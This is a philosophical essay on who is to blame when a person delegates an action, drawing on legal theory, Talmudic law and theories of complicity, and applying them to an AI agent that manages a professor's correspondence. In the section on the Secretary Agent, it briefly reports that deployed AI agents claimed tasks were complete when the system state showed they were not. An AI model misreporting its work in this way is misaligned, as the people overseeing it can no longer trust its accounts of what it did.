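# Moral responsibility and blame when a person delegates an action to a machine

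## What does blame require, and what is handed over when a machine is told to act?

Moral responsibility for delegated action concerns who deserves blame, and who owes an explanation, when one party tells another to do something and harm follows. Philosophers, theologians and lawyers have argued about this for centuries, nearly always about cases where both parties are human, such as a master and a servant, an officer and a soldier, or a client and a lawyer. The party that gives the instruction is the principal, and the party that carries it out is the executor. In recent years the executor has often been an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that uses tools to complete a task, for example by sending email or running code. Some philosophers believe that such machines open a "responsibility gap", in which a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it.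 Whether they are right depends on what those conditions are and on how much a person hands over by telling a machine to act.

### Four ways of being responsible

The word "responsible" has several senses, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated in 1968 with a story about a ship's captain, quoted in part in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*. The captain insists that winter storms were responsible for the loss of his ship. A criminal court finds him responsible for negligence, a civil court holds him responsible for the lost lives and property, and the narrator adds that he is morally responsible for many deaths. Hart drew four senses from the story: the duties of a role, causation, liability, and the mental capacity a person must have to answer for anything. Arguments about delegation need a slightly different division, between causing a harm, being answerable for it,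 being blameworthy for it and being liable for it.

A traffic accident shows the difference between causing damage, being answerable for it, being blameworthy and being liable. A man is carefully driving a hired car when a four-year-old boy runs into the road, and he steers into a parked car to avoid him. The boy helped to cause the damage, but nobody would demand that a child that young account for it. The driver also caused it, and he is answerable, meaning that the owner of the parked car can fairly expect him to explain what happened and own his part in it, whether or not he was at fault. He is not blameworthy, because blame requires a fault in what a person did, intended or neglected, and swerving was the right thing to do. He may still be liable, which means bound to pay compensation or undergo punishment, usually under law. If the hire contract obliges him to pay the first few hundred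 pounds of any damage to the hired car, whoever was at fault, he owes that money even though he deserves no criticism.

The swerve example comes from Duff (2009), *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, a short paper on the criminal law. Duff divides holding someone responsible into two stages. First, the owner treats the damage as the driver's doing and asks him to answer for it. The driver can justify what he did (avoiding the boy mattered more than the bodywork) or, in a different version of the accident, excuse it (he looks after his car, and the steering failed without warning). Both replies accept that the damage is his to explain. If he replies that Jones was driving, or that an unforeseeable fit had left him unconscious at the wheel, he denies that he has anything to answer for. The second stage, blame, follows only if his answer is missing or poor, for example if he swerved to avoid a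 snail or had neglected to have the car checked. Being answerable therefore creates a presumption of blame, which a good answer removes. Duff calls the second stage "liability", by which he means exposure to blame or criminal conviction, not liability to pay compensation.

Blame and legal punishment do not always coincide. A guest who carelessly breaks a Ming vase deserves blame but commits no crime, because the English offence of criminal damage requires intention or recklessness. Conversely, a person who causes polluting matter to enter controlled waters commits an offence even if he could not reasonably have known that he was doing so. Duff thinks that is unjust, because a conviction condemns the person as a wrongdoer as well as imposing a penalty.

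Philosophers disagree about whether a person who is not at fault has anything to answer for. They also use "answerability" in several ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* compares. For David Shoemaker, the term concerns a person's evaluative judgments, and there is nothing to answer for if the harm reflects no judgment that the person ought to revise. Bernard Williams imagined a careful lorry driver who blamelessly runs over a child, and Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) holds that this driver is still answerable. Shoemaker objects that a person needs an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what he did, and that an unforeseeable harm gives him none. Kiener's reply, restated in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), is that the driver could respond to those reasons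 earlier, by taking precautions against hitting people.

That reply seems right, but it covers only the duty to take precautions. Duff goes further and holds that people answer morally even for harms they cause purely by accident, such as taking someone's umbrella when they reasonably believe it is their own. The narrower claim is probably enough for delegation, because a person who starts a machine nearly always has a chance to take precautions first.

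### Control and knowledge

Blaming someone requires more than asking them for an explanation does, and philosophers usually set two conditions. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over what happened. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen. In Duff's vase example, the guest is part of the cause of the damage but is not to blame if either condition fails. If a child charges down the hall and knocks the guest into the vase, the guest lacked control. If the owner has just put the vase behind a door that the guest then opens, the guest did not know it was there and had no reason to know.

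Harry Frankfurt argued that a person can be responsible for an action even if he could not have done otherwise. In his example, Jones is considering an action while Black stands ready to interfere with his thinking if he looks like backing out. Jones never wavers, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted for his own reasons. Critics ask how Black could know in advance what Jones will do unless determinism is true, which is part of what is in dispute. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza conclude that responsibility needs only what they call guidance control, which means that the process that produced the action was the person's own and was of a kind that responds to reasons. A person acting under hypnosis lacks this control. A professor who types an instruction to a machine because she wants the result clearly has guidance control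 over her typing, but whether she controls what the machine does with the instruction is a separate question.

The knowledge condition is harder to define than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. Philosophers have proposed that John must be aware of four things to deserve blame: what he is doing (starting a treadmill, not switching on a light), what makes it wrong, what may come of it, and that he has a permissible alternative. They disagree about nearly every item. On consequences, some hold that John must believe this kind of injury might follow, and others that he need only believe somebody might get hurt. Many require only that the result be reasonably foreseeable.

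Ignorance does not always excuse, either. John may have thrown away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a sign that said what the button did. Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", an act by which a person causes his own later ignorance. Most philosophers would then blame him for the injury because of the earlier lapse. But Michael Zimmerman and others apply the awareness requirement to that lapse too. If blame requires awareness, John is to blame for throwing away the booklet only if he realised at the time that it was wrong and might leave him dangerously ignorant. People who throw away booklets rarely realise this, so the argument would excuse a great deal of ordinary carelessness. Its opponents answer that a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds the child the wrong thing seems blameworthy, even though the allergy never crossed her mind. The babysitter is a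 strong case, and the "should have known" in the usual statement of the condition supports it.

Computers make the knowledge condition for blame harder to apply because they hide most of what they do. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. One of its operators testified that she had grown used to its many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, and so failed to notice when the machine was set for an overdose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) uses the case as an example of how a machine's behaviour can weaken its user's ability to act responsibly. It is hard to say whether she should have known, because the machine displayed warnings but she had become used to disregarding them through working with it.

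### What an AI agent receives and what it settles

Baum and colleagues use an example they call the Secretary Agent. The head of a research group hands her professional correspondence to an AI agent. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules and declines meetings, and passes on whatever needs her attention, handling dozens of items an hour. Suppose she types one morning, "Clear my Thursday afternoon."

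By then the software has standing instructions, which she wrote earlier or the deployer, the organisation that configured the agent and made it available, supplied. These might require it to be courteous, keep unpublished work confidential and ask her before replying to journalists. It also has access to her calendar and mail account. The AI model at its centre receives the standing instructions, the four-word request and a description of the available tools, all as text, and produces a next step, such as a command to list Thursday's appointments. The surrounding software runs the command and feeds the result back to the model, which produces another step. This repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of a command.

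Most of what matters happens inside that loop. Thursday afternoon holds a budget meeting, a call with a collaborator and a doctoral student's supervision. The request leaves open whether "clear" means cancel or move, and what reason people should get, so the model's output settles both. Suppose the budget meeting and the call move to Friday, and the student gets a polite cancellation with no new date.

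A human secretary would face the same gaps, but might know from years in the office that this professor never cancels on students. Baum and colleagues emphasise this difference. A human subordinate absorbs an organisation's values through training and from colleagues, and a manager can ask him whether he sees why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that neither channel is reliable with an AI agent, so the principal has to write down much of what a person would pick up. An AI agent will answer if she asks whether it sees the point, but she may not be able to predict from that answer how it will handle later emails.

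She also cannot count on the software to flag a doubtful request. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow from management theory the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They argue that for current AI systems this zone includes roughly every request that does not trigger a safety filter or conflict with a standing instruction.

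Before the agent acts, the professor sees her own instructions and, if she has set things up that way, a plan to approve. She could insist on approving every email, but then she would be doing the secretary's job. Afterwards she has a summary, the sent folder and possibly a log. The summary may be false. Baum and colleagues cite a live test of deployed agents in which Shapira and colleagues catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. Even a true record can mislead her if she reads it one line at a time. In the Secretary Agent example, each declined meeting has a reasonable explanation on its own, but because students tend to write at short notice, they lose far more meetings over a week than anyone else. The professor cares about supervision and would reject that pattern, but she will see it only if she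 looks at the week as a whole.

She therefore only partly meets the two conditions. She controlled the request, the standing instructions and the decision to use the software, but not the choice of whom to cancel. She did not know that the student would lose out, though she could foresee that somebody might. According to a principle of Carolina Sartorio's, a person who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided the knowledge conditions hold. The professor is clearly responsible for her request, and the request led to the cancellation. How specific her foresight had to be remains an open question, the same one that divided philosophers over Mary's broken arm.

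### What delegation hands over

The name "AI agent" makes blame and delegation harder to think about because "agent" has several meanings. In law, an agent is a representative with the power to act for a principal and commit her to things. In philosophy, an agent is the doer of an action, as opposed to the "patient", whom the action affects. In computing, an agent is a kind of program. Someone who hears that "the agent cancelled the meeting" can easily assume that the program had authority to cancel it or might deserve the blame, but the name is not evidence of either. "Autonomy" is also ambiguous. Moral philosophers use it to mean that a person acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically her own, while computer scientists usually mean that a system can work through complex tasks for long periods without a human in the loop.

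To delegate is to give a person or machine a task to carry out on one's behalf, with some discretion over how to do it and whatever access the work requires. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind define "intelligent delegation" as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also includes a "transfer of authority, responsibility, accountability", along with clear roles and boundaries, clarity of intent and ways of establishing trust. They intend the definition to cover both humans and AI systems, whether they are delegating the task or carrying it out.

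The task does pass to the software. She no longer has to write the emails.

Authority is less simple. She has allowed the software to rearrange her afternoon in her name, but she keeps the power to do it herself, so "grant" is a better word than "transfer". Authority also differs from access. Her mail account will send whatever the software submits, including an unpublished manuscript that a correspondent has requested, even if she has not authorised the software to send it. How much authority she has granted depends partly on whether she permitted an act, set a goal or specified what to do.

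The definition is weakest in its treatment of responsibility. The word can refer to a duty that someone has beforehand or to a judgment on her afterwards, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on responsibility calls prospective and retrospective responsibility. A human secretary can take on a duty, such as keeping the diary in order, and people can then hold him to it. The handover is real but incomplete, because the professor keeps her own duty to her students and has to choose and supervise the secretary with it in mind. It is doubtful whether software can have a duty at all, and Tomašev and colleagues themselves describe present AI agents as severely lacking in the capacity for moral decisions. They also warn that without some framework for responsibility it becomes unclear who is culpable when a delegated task goes wrong. That worry is hard to reconcile with a definition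 on which responsibility has already been transferred.

Accountability after the action shifts least of all. The student whose supervision has vanished can still ask the professor why, and she still owes him an answer even though she delegated the task. She may have a good one. But if she says only that the software did it, she is making the same kind of reply as the driver who said that Jones was at the wheel, and that reply works only if the software is enough like Jones. Even naming a human secretary might not excuse her, since he would have been acting on her instruction.

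## When one person acts on another's instruction, who is responsible?

If the professor's secretary were a man and not a program, the student who lost her supervision could complain to two people: the professor, who wanted her afternoon free, and the secretary, who chose whom to put off and sent the email. Lawyers, rabbis and philosophers have long disagreed about whose act this is. Some treat it as the principal's own. The Talmud contains nearly the opposite rule for wrongdoing, under which only the person who commits the wrong is responsible. Many criminal lawyers hold that the executor's free and informed choice separates the principal from the result. Others ask what each party contributed instead of looking for a single doer. A missed meeting hardly tests these views, because the stakes are so low. They give different answers when the instruction is to commit a crime, or when the executor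 does more than the principal asked.

### Acting through another person

The old legal maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se* means that whoever acts through another does the act himself. It works best for property and contracts. If a woman authorises her solicitor to sell her house, she has sold it once he signs, even if she was asleep at the time, and the buyer can hold her to the bargain. The maxim does not extend to personal acts, so she could not send the solicitor to sit an examination for her.

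Thomas Hobbes set out a theory of responsibility for delegated action in chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), using words from the theatre. The "actor" speaks or acts for somebody else, and the "author" owns those words and deeds. Hobbes compares the right to do an action, which he calls authority, to the ownership of property. An actor with authority makes agreements that bind the author as if the author had made them in person, but only within the limits of the commission. If the actor falsely claims to have authority, the agreement binds only the actor.

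Hobbes then applies the theory to wrongdoing. Suppose a servant who has promised to obey his master is commanded to do something against the law of nature (Hobbes's name for the basic rules of conduct that reason discovers). According to Hobbes, only the master breaks that law. The action is not the servant's, and the servant would do wrong by refusing, because he would break his promise. This is very hard to believe. A promise of obedience may oblige a servant to do foolish or unpleasant things, but few people would accept that it obliges him to drown a child, and if it does not, he cannot use the promise as an excuse. Hobbes also calls the deed "owned" by the master without explaining how a movement of one person's hand becomes another person's deed.

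Ludwig (2017) offers a modern explanation in *Proxy Agency*, calling the executor a "proxy". A proxy action is an act by one party that counts as the act of another who authorised it. Ludwig begins with activities that exist only because people follow rules on purpose. Two people moving pieces on a board are playing chess only if both are intentionally following its rules. Within such activities, people can agree to give a thing a function it does not have by nature, as they do with a banknote or the piece that serves as the white king. They can also give functions to people, such as senators and police officers, who normally have to accept the role to hold it.

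In the simplest case, a company appoints a spokeswoman and gives her a message, and the audience understands the arrangement. When she delivers that message in her role as spokeswoman, her speaking counts as the company's announcement. It does not count if the company never authorised her or if she delivers a different message. The company's authorisation is therefore part of the announcement as well as one of its causes. Ludwig compares this with painting a wall blue, which is itself the colouring of the wall and not the cause of a later colouring.

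The analysis also covers executors who have discretion. If a man gives a woman power of attorney (formal authority to act for him) and lets her invest his money as she thinks best, he counts as buying the shares she picks. He intentionally handles his investments through her, but only she intentionally buys those particular shares. If she has authority to appoint others, their acts can also count as his. By contrast, when a court-appointed guardian sells a child's property, the guardian acts for the child, but we would not say that the child sells it, because the child authorised nobody.

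Ludwig's theory fits the house sale well and shows why an ordered killing is different. He points out that you cannot butter your bread by having somebody else butter it. In his view, all proxy actions are things that people can only do intentionally, like announcing a policy or filing for bankruptcy. Killing is not one of them, since people can kill by accident and without any rules or audience. Whatever conventions a gang adopted, the gunman's shot would not become the boss's shot in the way that the solicitor's signature becomes the owner's sale.

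Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. If Brian kills Scott on someone's orders, Garcia-Godinez denies that the person who gave the order killed Scott by proxy, though we might loosely say so. Authorising someone means passing on a power that one has oneself, and nobody has the power to make a murder legitimate. He compares a mafia boss who "authorises" a hitman with a player in a board game who "authorises" another player to buy a country, a purchase that has no force once the game is over. Both philosophers therefore treat an act as the principal's only in a range of mostly lawful business, and neither lets the person who carries out a crime escape responsibility in the way Hobbes did.

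### No agency for a sin

The rabbis of the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and debate, had their own version of the Latin maxim: a person's agent is like the person himself. A man could betroth a wife or bring an offering through someone else. The rabbis made an exception for wrongdoing. Their argument for it, in the tractate on betrothal (translated in Hadran's *Kiddushin 42*), starts from an earlier ruling about a man who sends a source of fire with someone else. If the messenger is a child, or an adult whom the law regards as incompetent, the sender is exempt in a human court but liable before Heaven. If the messenger is a competent adult, the messenger is liable and the sender is not.

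The rabbis ask why the sender is not liable in the second case, since his agent is supposed to be like himself. They answer that there is no agency for a transgression, because when a master's words conflict with a pupil's, one should obey the master. Here God is the master, and the sender is only a fellow pupil.

That question can be read as about the executor, who ignored a higher order, or about the sender. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *A Shaliach for an Aveira* attributes to the medieval commentators known as the Tosafists the idea that a sender who asks someone to commit a sin is probably not serious, because he would expect a refusal.

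The two readings give different results when the executor does not know that the act is a sin. He has heard only one order, and the sender has every reason to expect him to carry it out. Siegel describes the dispute over this case in *Shelichut le-Dvar Aveira and the Heter Mekhira*. The Tosafists held the sender accountable, and the sixteenth-century authority Moses Isserles agreed. By the same reasoning, the sender is accountable if he picks someone known to commit that sin without hesitation. Other authorities base the rule on scripture and hold that it protects the sender even in these cases. The verse concerns a man who slaughters an offering outside the Temple, and the rabbis took its emphatic phrase "that man" to exclude anyone who had sent him.

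The rule has three exceptions. Someone who gets another person to use Temple property is liable for the misuse. According to the school of Hillel, someone looking after another person's goods is also liable if he tells his servant to help himself to them. A thief who has someone else slaughter or sell the sheep or ox he stole must repay the owner four or five times over. The rabbis declined to generalise from these cases because of a technical principle that a lesson found in two verses does not extend to other cases.

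The Talmud, in a passage available on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, discusses a man who tells his agent to kill someone. The standard ruling is that the killer is liable and the sender exempt. But Shammai the Elder held the sender liable, citing the prophet Nathan's words to King David. David had his general Joab put Uriah where the fighting was worst, the Ammonites killed him, and Nathan told David that he had slain Uriah with their sword. One explanation in the Talmud is that Shammai meant liability before Heaven, and that his opponents disagreed only about its severity. Another clears David entirely, on the ground that Uriah had rebelled by calling Joab his lord in front of the king. Maimonides later ruled that someone who hires a killer is himself a murderer and deserves death at the hands of Heaven, according to The Yeshiva World's *From the Daf*.

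The Talmudic rule is strongest when applied to an executor who says he was only doing as he was told. He knew the act was wrong, nobody forced him, and the order gave him no right to do it. The rule is much weaker as a judgment on the sender. On most of these readings, it limits what a human court may punish but still leaves the sender guilty of something. Its reasoning also depends on the sender being able to expect a refusal, and a king with an obedient general could not honestly claim to expect one.

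### When a free choice breaks the chain

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré reached a related conclusion in *Causation in the Law* (1959) without appealing to divine command. They studied how lawyers and ordinary people pick out the cause of a harm. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into the bracken. The flames are about to die out when a second, unconnected man pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Most people would say the second man caused the fire, although it would not have happened without the cigarette. If an ordinary breeze had revived the flames, they would blame the first man. Hart and Honoré conclude that we normally stop tracing causes back once we reach a free, deliberate and informed act by someone who means to do the harm.

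The House of Lords applied this reasoning in *R v Kennedy* in 2007. Simon Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The judges quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because Bosque was an adult who knew what he was taking and chose to take it.

An order is unlike a discarded cigarette, since the person who gives it wants somebody to act on it. Hart and Honoré therefore treat ordering or persuading as a relation of its own, in which one person gives another a reason to act. Unlike bracken set alight by a cigarette, a burglar can think about an order and decide whether to obey it. Whoever ordered the burglary has therefore not burgled the house himself, but the law can still punish him for getting someone else to do it. Sanford Kadish, an American criminal lawyer, argued in 1985 that this is why the criminal law needs a separate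 doctrine of complicity. England has had one in statute since 1861. The Act makes anyone who counsels or procures a serious offence punishable "as a principal offender". Criminal lawyers use "principal" for the person who commits the offence, not the person who orders it. *Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman, 2021) quotes the Act and argues that the law should abandon the doctrine.

If the executor does not know what he is doing, or is too young to understand it, the principal is treated as the doer. Criminal lawyers call such an executor an "innocent agent". In an English case of 1840, Catherine Michael gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and told her that it was medicine for Michael's baby. The nurse thought that the baby did not need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son later took it down and gave the baby a dose, and the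 baby died. The judges upheld Michael's conviction for murder. Neither the nurse nor the boy had made a free and informed choice to poison anyone, so their actions did not relieve Michael of responsibility for the death she had intended. Under the Talmudic ruling about fire, by contrast, a man who sends fire with a child is not liable in a human court, even though nobody else can be made to pay for the damage.

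Many executors fall between Bosque and the five-year-old. In Shakespeare's play, Iago convinces Othello that Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Othello is not an innocent agent, because he knows he is killing his wife and means to. But he would not have killed her if he had known the truth, which Iago kept from him. Whether his choice was "informed" depends on how much a killer has to know, and it is similarly hard to say whether an executor's choice under threat is "free". People can be deceived or frightened to different degrees, and a theory on which the chain either breaks or holds has no good way to describe these cases.

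It is also doubtful that another person's intervention reduces someone's responsibility more than a natural event would. Suppose a man plants a bomb and lights the fuse, but it goes out, and a passer-by who happens to hate the same victim relights it. The bomber seems less responsible for the death than if his own fuse had burned to the end, but his responsibility would seem just as reduced if lightning had relit it. In both cases, his link to the death is weaker because what he did was not enough to cause it. Michael Zimmerman, whose argument about ignorance and blame came up earlier, concluded in 1985 that intervening agents are not special in this respect.

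A person who orders a killing plans to bring about the death through someone else's decision. If the executor obeys, the death happens just as planned, which makes this case different from that of the failed fuse.

### Answering for a contribution

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), starts from harms that no single participant controls. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would have burned in much the same way without any one of them. If each man were accountable only for the difference he made, hardly any of them would be accountable for the destruction. Kutz therefore holds that a person is accountable for what others do when he intentionally takes part in the wrong they do, even if his own part makes no difference. On this view, a gang leader who orders a killing that his man had already decided to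 commit is accountable for it because he took part, even if his order changed nothing.

Garcia-Godinez notes that Kutz and the legal philosopher John Gardner disagree about whether complicity requires causation, though they agree that an accomplice participates in somebody else's wrong. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), do require a contribution. They hold that an accomplice's blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much he contributed to it, how far he acted knowingly and voluntarily, and how far he shared the wrongdoer's purpose. One of their cases is the camps for Rwandan refugees after the genocide of 1994, where the men who had organised the killings controlled much of the aid. A doctor who worked there may have been right to stay, even though she contributed to a wrong that she hated.

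The doctor fits this approach well because she clearly had some part in what the militias did but was clearly not its author. Someone who orders a crime fits it less well. "Accomplice" suggests a minor helper in another person's project, but when a man orders a killing, the project is his and the gunman is helping him. Saba Bazargan-Forward tries to address this by basing complicity on the roles that promises, requests and commands create. As Garcia-Godinez describes the view, one party deliberates, and his wrongful purpose becomes part of what the other party does. Garcia-Godinez objects that this suits only masters and servants, since a proxy is an autonomous person with reasons of his own. That may be right, but many criminal orders are given within that kind of relationship.

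Garcia-Godinez's own account combines the principal's authorship of the act with blame for both parties, and it states its conditions in more detail than the other accounts do. Both parties, who may be individuals or organisations, must be capable of acting intentionally. They must agree to the arrangement and accept their roles in it. The principal must authorise an act that he is entitled to perform under the applicable rules, which can be legal, moral or customary. The proxy must then perform that act intentionally and within the limits of his authority. The two need not have the same reasons for acting. The owner of a house may want the money from its sale, while the estate agent sells it because he has taken on the job.

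If all this holds, the proxy action consists of two events, the authorisation and the execution, and requires both. Garcia-Godinez infers that both parties are to blame if the action is wrong, unless one of them has an excuse, such as blameless ignorance. For instance, if an owner sells a defective house through an estate agent, and both knew or should have known about the defect, both are to blame.

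Garcia-Godinez treats the duty to pay compensation separately. If the proxy stayed within his authority, the principal is the author of the act and owes compensation to the people it harmed. If the proxy exceeded his authority, the proxy is the author and must compensate for the damage. Garcia-Godinez describes this as a duty to the principal, so it is rather unclear what the proxy owes an injured outsider. For example, a company is liable for a false safety statement that it authorised its spokeswoman to make, but she is liable if she disregarded relevant information or was careless about her instructions. In that case, the company may also be liable if it failed to supervise her properly.

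Either party can sometimes avoid liability because of a change in the proxy's authority, a conflict of interest or improper conduct. Suppose the company withdraws the spokeswoman's permission to discuss prices, and she reveals them before she hears about the change. On Garcia-Godinez's account, the company may argue that it is not liable because she exceeded her amended authority. But she seems fully excused from blame, since she could not have known. It would be odd if nobody had to compensate a person who lost money as a result, so this exception probably needs a rule about telling the proxy first.

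The account is also limited by its own premise that a principal can authorise only what he is entitled to do. The wrong in a proxy action must then lie in how the proxy carries it out or in the circumstances, like the silence about the defect in the house, and never in the authorised act itself. Garcia-Godinez does not present his account as a theory of every relationship, and for a plainly criminal order we have to return to complicity.

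### Why blame is not a fixed sum

Garcia-Godinez writes that a principal and a proxy share responsibility, but explains that he does not mean 50 per cent each. If a gang kills someone, each member is to blame for the killing, not just for his own part in it.

How responsible someone is for a harm depends on what he did, what he knew and how his act led to the harm, not on how guilty anyone else is. For example, two gunmen who have never met might shoot the same man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. The first gunman did everything he would have done alone, with the same intention and the same result. If there were a fixed amount of blame for each death, the second gunman's arrival would halve the first one's guilt, and a murderer could reduce his guilt by bringing accomplices. Zimmerman made this point in 1985, when he objected to the idea that responsibility is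 a pie to be divided among everyone involved.

An order and its execution are more like a case in which the victim is so tough that it takes both gunmen's bullets to kill him. Zimmerman thinks each gunman is still as responsible as if he had acted alone. He argues that every killing depends partly on circumstances, such as the victim's not wearing a bulletproof vest, and that the other man's bullet is just one more circumstance. This is not entirely convincing, because another person's shot seems to be a cause of the death in a way that the lack of a vest is not, so each gunman only contributed to it. But even if that makes each somewhat less responsible, neither has passed any responsibility to the other. The first gunman would be just as responsible if the second bullet had come from a gun that fell off a shelf. He also aimed to kill and broke the same duty in every version, and blame depends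 on those things at least as much as on how much he contributed to the death.

Compensation, unlike blame, is a fixed total to be divided. If the victim of two fraudsters loses £10,000, the payments should normally add up to £10,000, so the more one fraudster pays, the less the other owes. Garcia-Godinez points out that an insurance company can even pay in place of a principal or proxy. Being insured does not make either of them less to blame. People who talk about "shifting" responsibility may well be thinking of compensation.

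The principal can still be greatly to blame and the executor hardly at all. Michael's nurse was innocent because she did not know what was in the bottle. If she had recognised the laudanum and agreed to give it to the baby, she would have been a murderer too, and Michael would have been no less guilty. Hypnotised executors are also blameless, because they lack control. In both cases the executor is excused by their own ignorance or lack of control, even though the principal caused it.

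### An order obeyed and an order exceeded

Suppose an officer orders a soldier to shoot an unarmed prisoner. The soldier knows the prisoner is harmless and could refuse at no great risk to himself, but he shoots. Under Hobbes's theory, the soldier is innocent if he had promised to obey. International lawyers rejected that defence after the Second World War. Under the principles the United Nations' International Law Commission drew from the Nuremberg trials, an order does not relieve a person of responsibility if a moral choice was in fact possible for him. The Talmudic rule is right about the soldier but too lenient on the officer, at least in a human court. Hart and Honoré are correct that the soldier did the shooting, but we can infer rather little from that about how bad the officer is.

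The most plausible verdict is that both men are fully to blame. The officer wanted the prisoner dead and used his rank to get it done. The soldier knew what he was doing and could have said no. We can condemn either man without weighing his blame against the other's. If the officer had threatened to have the soldier shot for refusing, the soldier would have much more of an excuse, but the officer would be no better, and he would have wronged the soldier as well.

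A lawful execution exists only because of rules about courts, sentences and warrants, whereas no such rules underlie the officer's order. Ludwig's analysis can therefore apply to the execution, and it makes sense to say that the state has executed the prisoner through its officials.

Suppose a lender sends a man to collect a debt, with instructions to ask politely and leave if the debtor refuses, and the collector breaks the debtor's arm. The theories mostly agree about this case. For Hobbes, the lender is bound only as far as his commission to the collector goes. Hart and Honoré would trace the injury no further back than the collector, because he broke the arm freely. Even in the Talmudic exception for Temple property, where the sender is normally liable, an agent who departs from his instructions becomes liable himself. Garcia-Godinez would say that the collector exceeded his authority.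 Grace Paterson adds a test that helps with less obvious cases. According to Altner and Rachar's (2024) *Introduction* to a journal issue on group agency, the test makes a principal responsible just as if she had acted herself when the proxy had her authority and acted in a way that is coherent from her perspective. An assault is not coherent from the perspective of a lender who wanted only a polite request.

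When an executor goes beyond an order, the person who gave it can still be responsible for the part that was carried out. Maimonides considers a thief who tells someone to slaughter a stolen animal, which the executor does on the Sabbath. The executor is responsible for breaking the Sabbath, but the thief still owes the heavy fine for the slaughter. One commentator explains that the thief asked only for the slaughter and never imagined that it would happen on the Sabbath. Siegel points out that this cannot be the whole explanation, because elsewhere Maimonides applies the same ruling to a thief who did ask for the slaughter to be done on the Sabbath. The basic idea is still sensible. If the collector had taken the money as well as breaking the arm, the lender would be responsible for the collection even though he never asked for the violence.

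The lender may also be to blame for the broken arm. If he knew that the collector had injured debtors before, he is to blame for sending him, whatever instructions he gave, and the collector's guilt does not reduce his own. An employer who is not at fault may also have to pay for an employee's wrong, but that is a matter of liability rather than blame. The collector clearly exceeded his instructions because the lender had told him to leave if the debtor refused. If the lender had said only that he wanted his money by Friday, it would be much harder to tell whether the collector had exceeded them.

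## What difference does it make whether one permits, sets a goal or specifies the deed?

The lender who told his collector to ask politely had specified the deed. If he had said only that he wanted his money by Friday, he would have set a goal, stating the result and leaving the means to the collector. If he had told the collector that he could use the firm's name, he would have given a permission, which makes an act allowed or possible without asking for it. These are separate features of an instruction, and any of them can be present without the others, so they don't form a scale on which blame decreases from an order down to a permission.

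An invented case makes them easier to compare. A landlord wants to relet a flat at a higher rent, but the tenant pays on time and her lease has another year to run. His assistant sends her a forged eviction notice. It has a court's crest and a made-up case number, it orders her to leave within fourteen days, and it comes with a covering letter in the landlord's name. She believes it and moves out. The assistant does the same thing in every version of the story, and only the landlord's earlier instruction differs. He said one of these:

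- "Send her this forged notice."
- "Get the flat empty by June."
- "You may write in my name."
- "Get it empty, whatever it takes."

"Send her this forged notice" specifies an act but no result, and an assistant who had never heard about the rent could carry it out without knowing its purpose. "Get the flat empty by June" sets a goal and leaves the means open. "You may write in my name" only gives permission. "Get it empty, whatever it takes" combines a goal with a permission so wide that it seems to rule nothing out. The landlord could instead have said "Get it empty by June, but only by offering her money", which combines the same goal with a narrow range of means. If he had also dictated the offer, he would have specified the deed.

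Permission can grant authority, access or both. The landlord gives the assistant authority to sign for him by saying "you may", and access by handing over headed paper and a stamp of his signature. Neither gives the assistant the right to forge a court document, because a principal can authorise only what he is entitled to do, as Garcia-Godinez held.

### One act, several descriptions

When the assistant posts the notice, he moves his arm, posts a letter, deceives the tenant and helps to empty the flat. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, held that a single action can have many descriptions, and that a person may know he is doing it under some of them but not others. In one of her examples, reprinted in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is oak, that it belongs to Smith or that his saw is squeaking. To find out which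 descriptions are intentional, we ask him "Why are you doing that?", meaning what his reason is. If he truthfully replies that he did not know he was doing it, the action was not intentional under that description. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and his father unintentionally with the same blow.

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps drinking water into the cistern of a house whose inhabitants are organising mass murder. Somebody has poisoned the source and told him so. If we ask why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is pumping. He is pumping to fill the cistern, and he is filling it to poison the people in the house. Each answer gives the intention behind the action before it.

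We can ask the landlord the same questions. If he told the assistant "Send her this forged notice", he has an answer to each one. He spoke to the assistant to have the notice sent, he wanted it sent so that the tenant would think a court had ordered her out, and he wanted her to think so because then she would go. If he said "Get the flat empty by June", his answers leave out the notice and the false belief, because the assistant chose those steps. When the tenant asks him why he deceived her, he can truthfully say that he did not know anyone had.

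Anscombe also considers a man who directs a project without seeing it and knows what his workers are doing because he gave the orders. She asks how this can be knowledge when the workers may not have followed his orders. The landlord who specified the forged notice knows in this way, if he knows at all, that it is on its way to the tenant, while the landlord who set the goal knows only that somebody is getting the tenant out of his flat.

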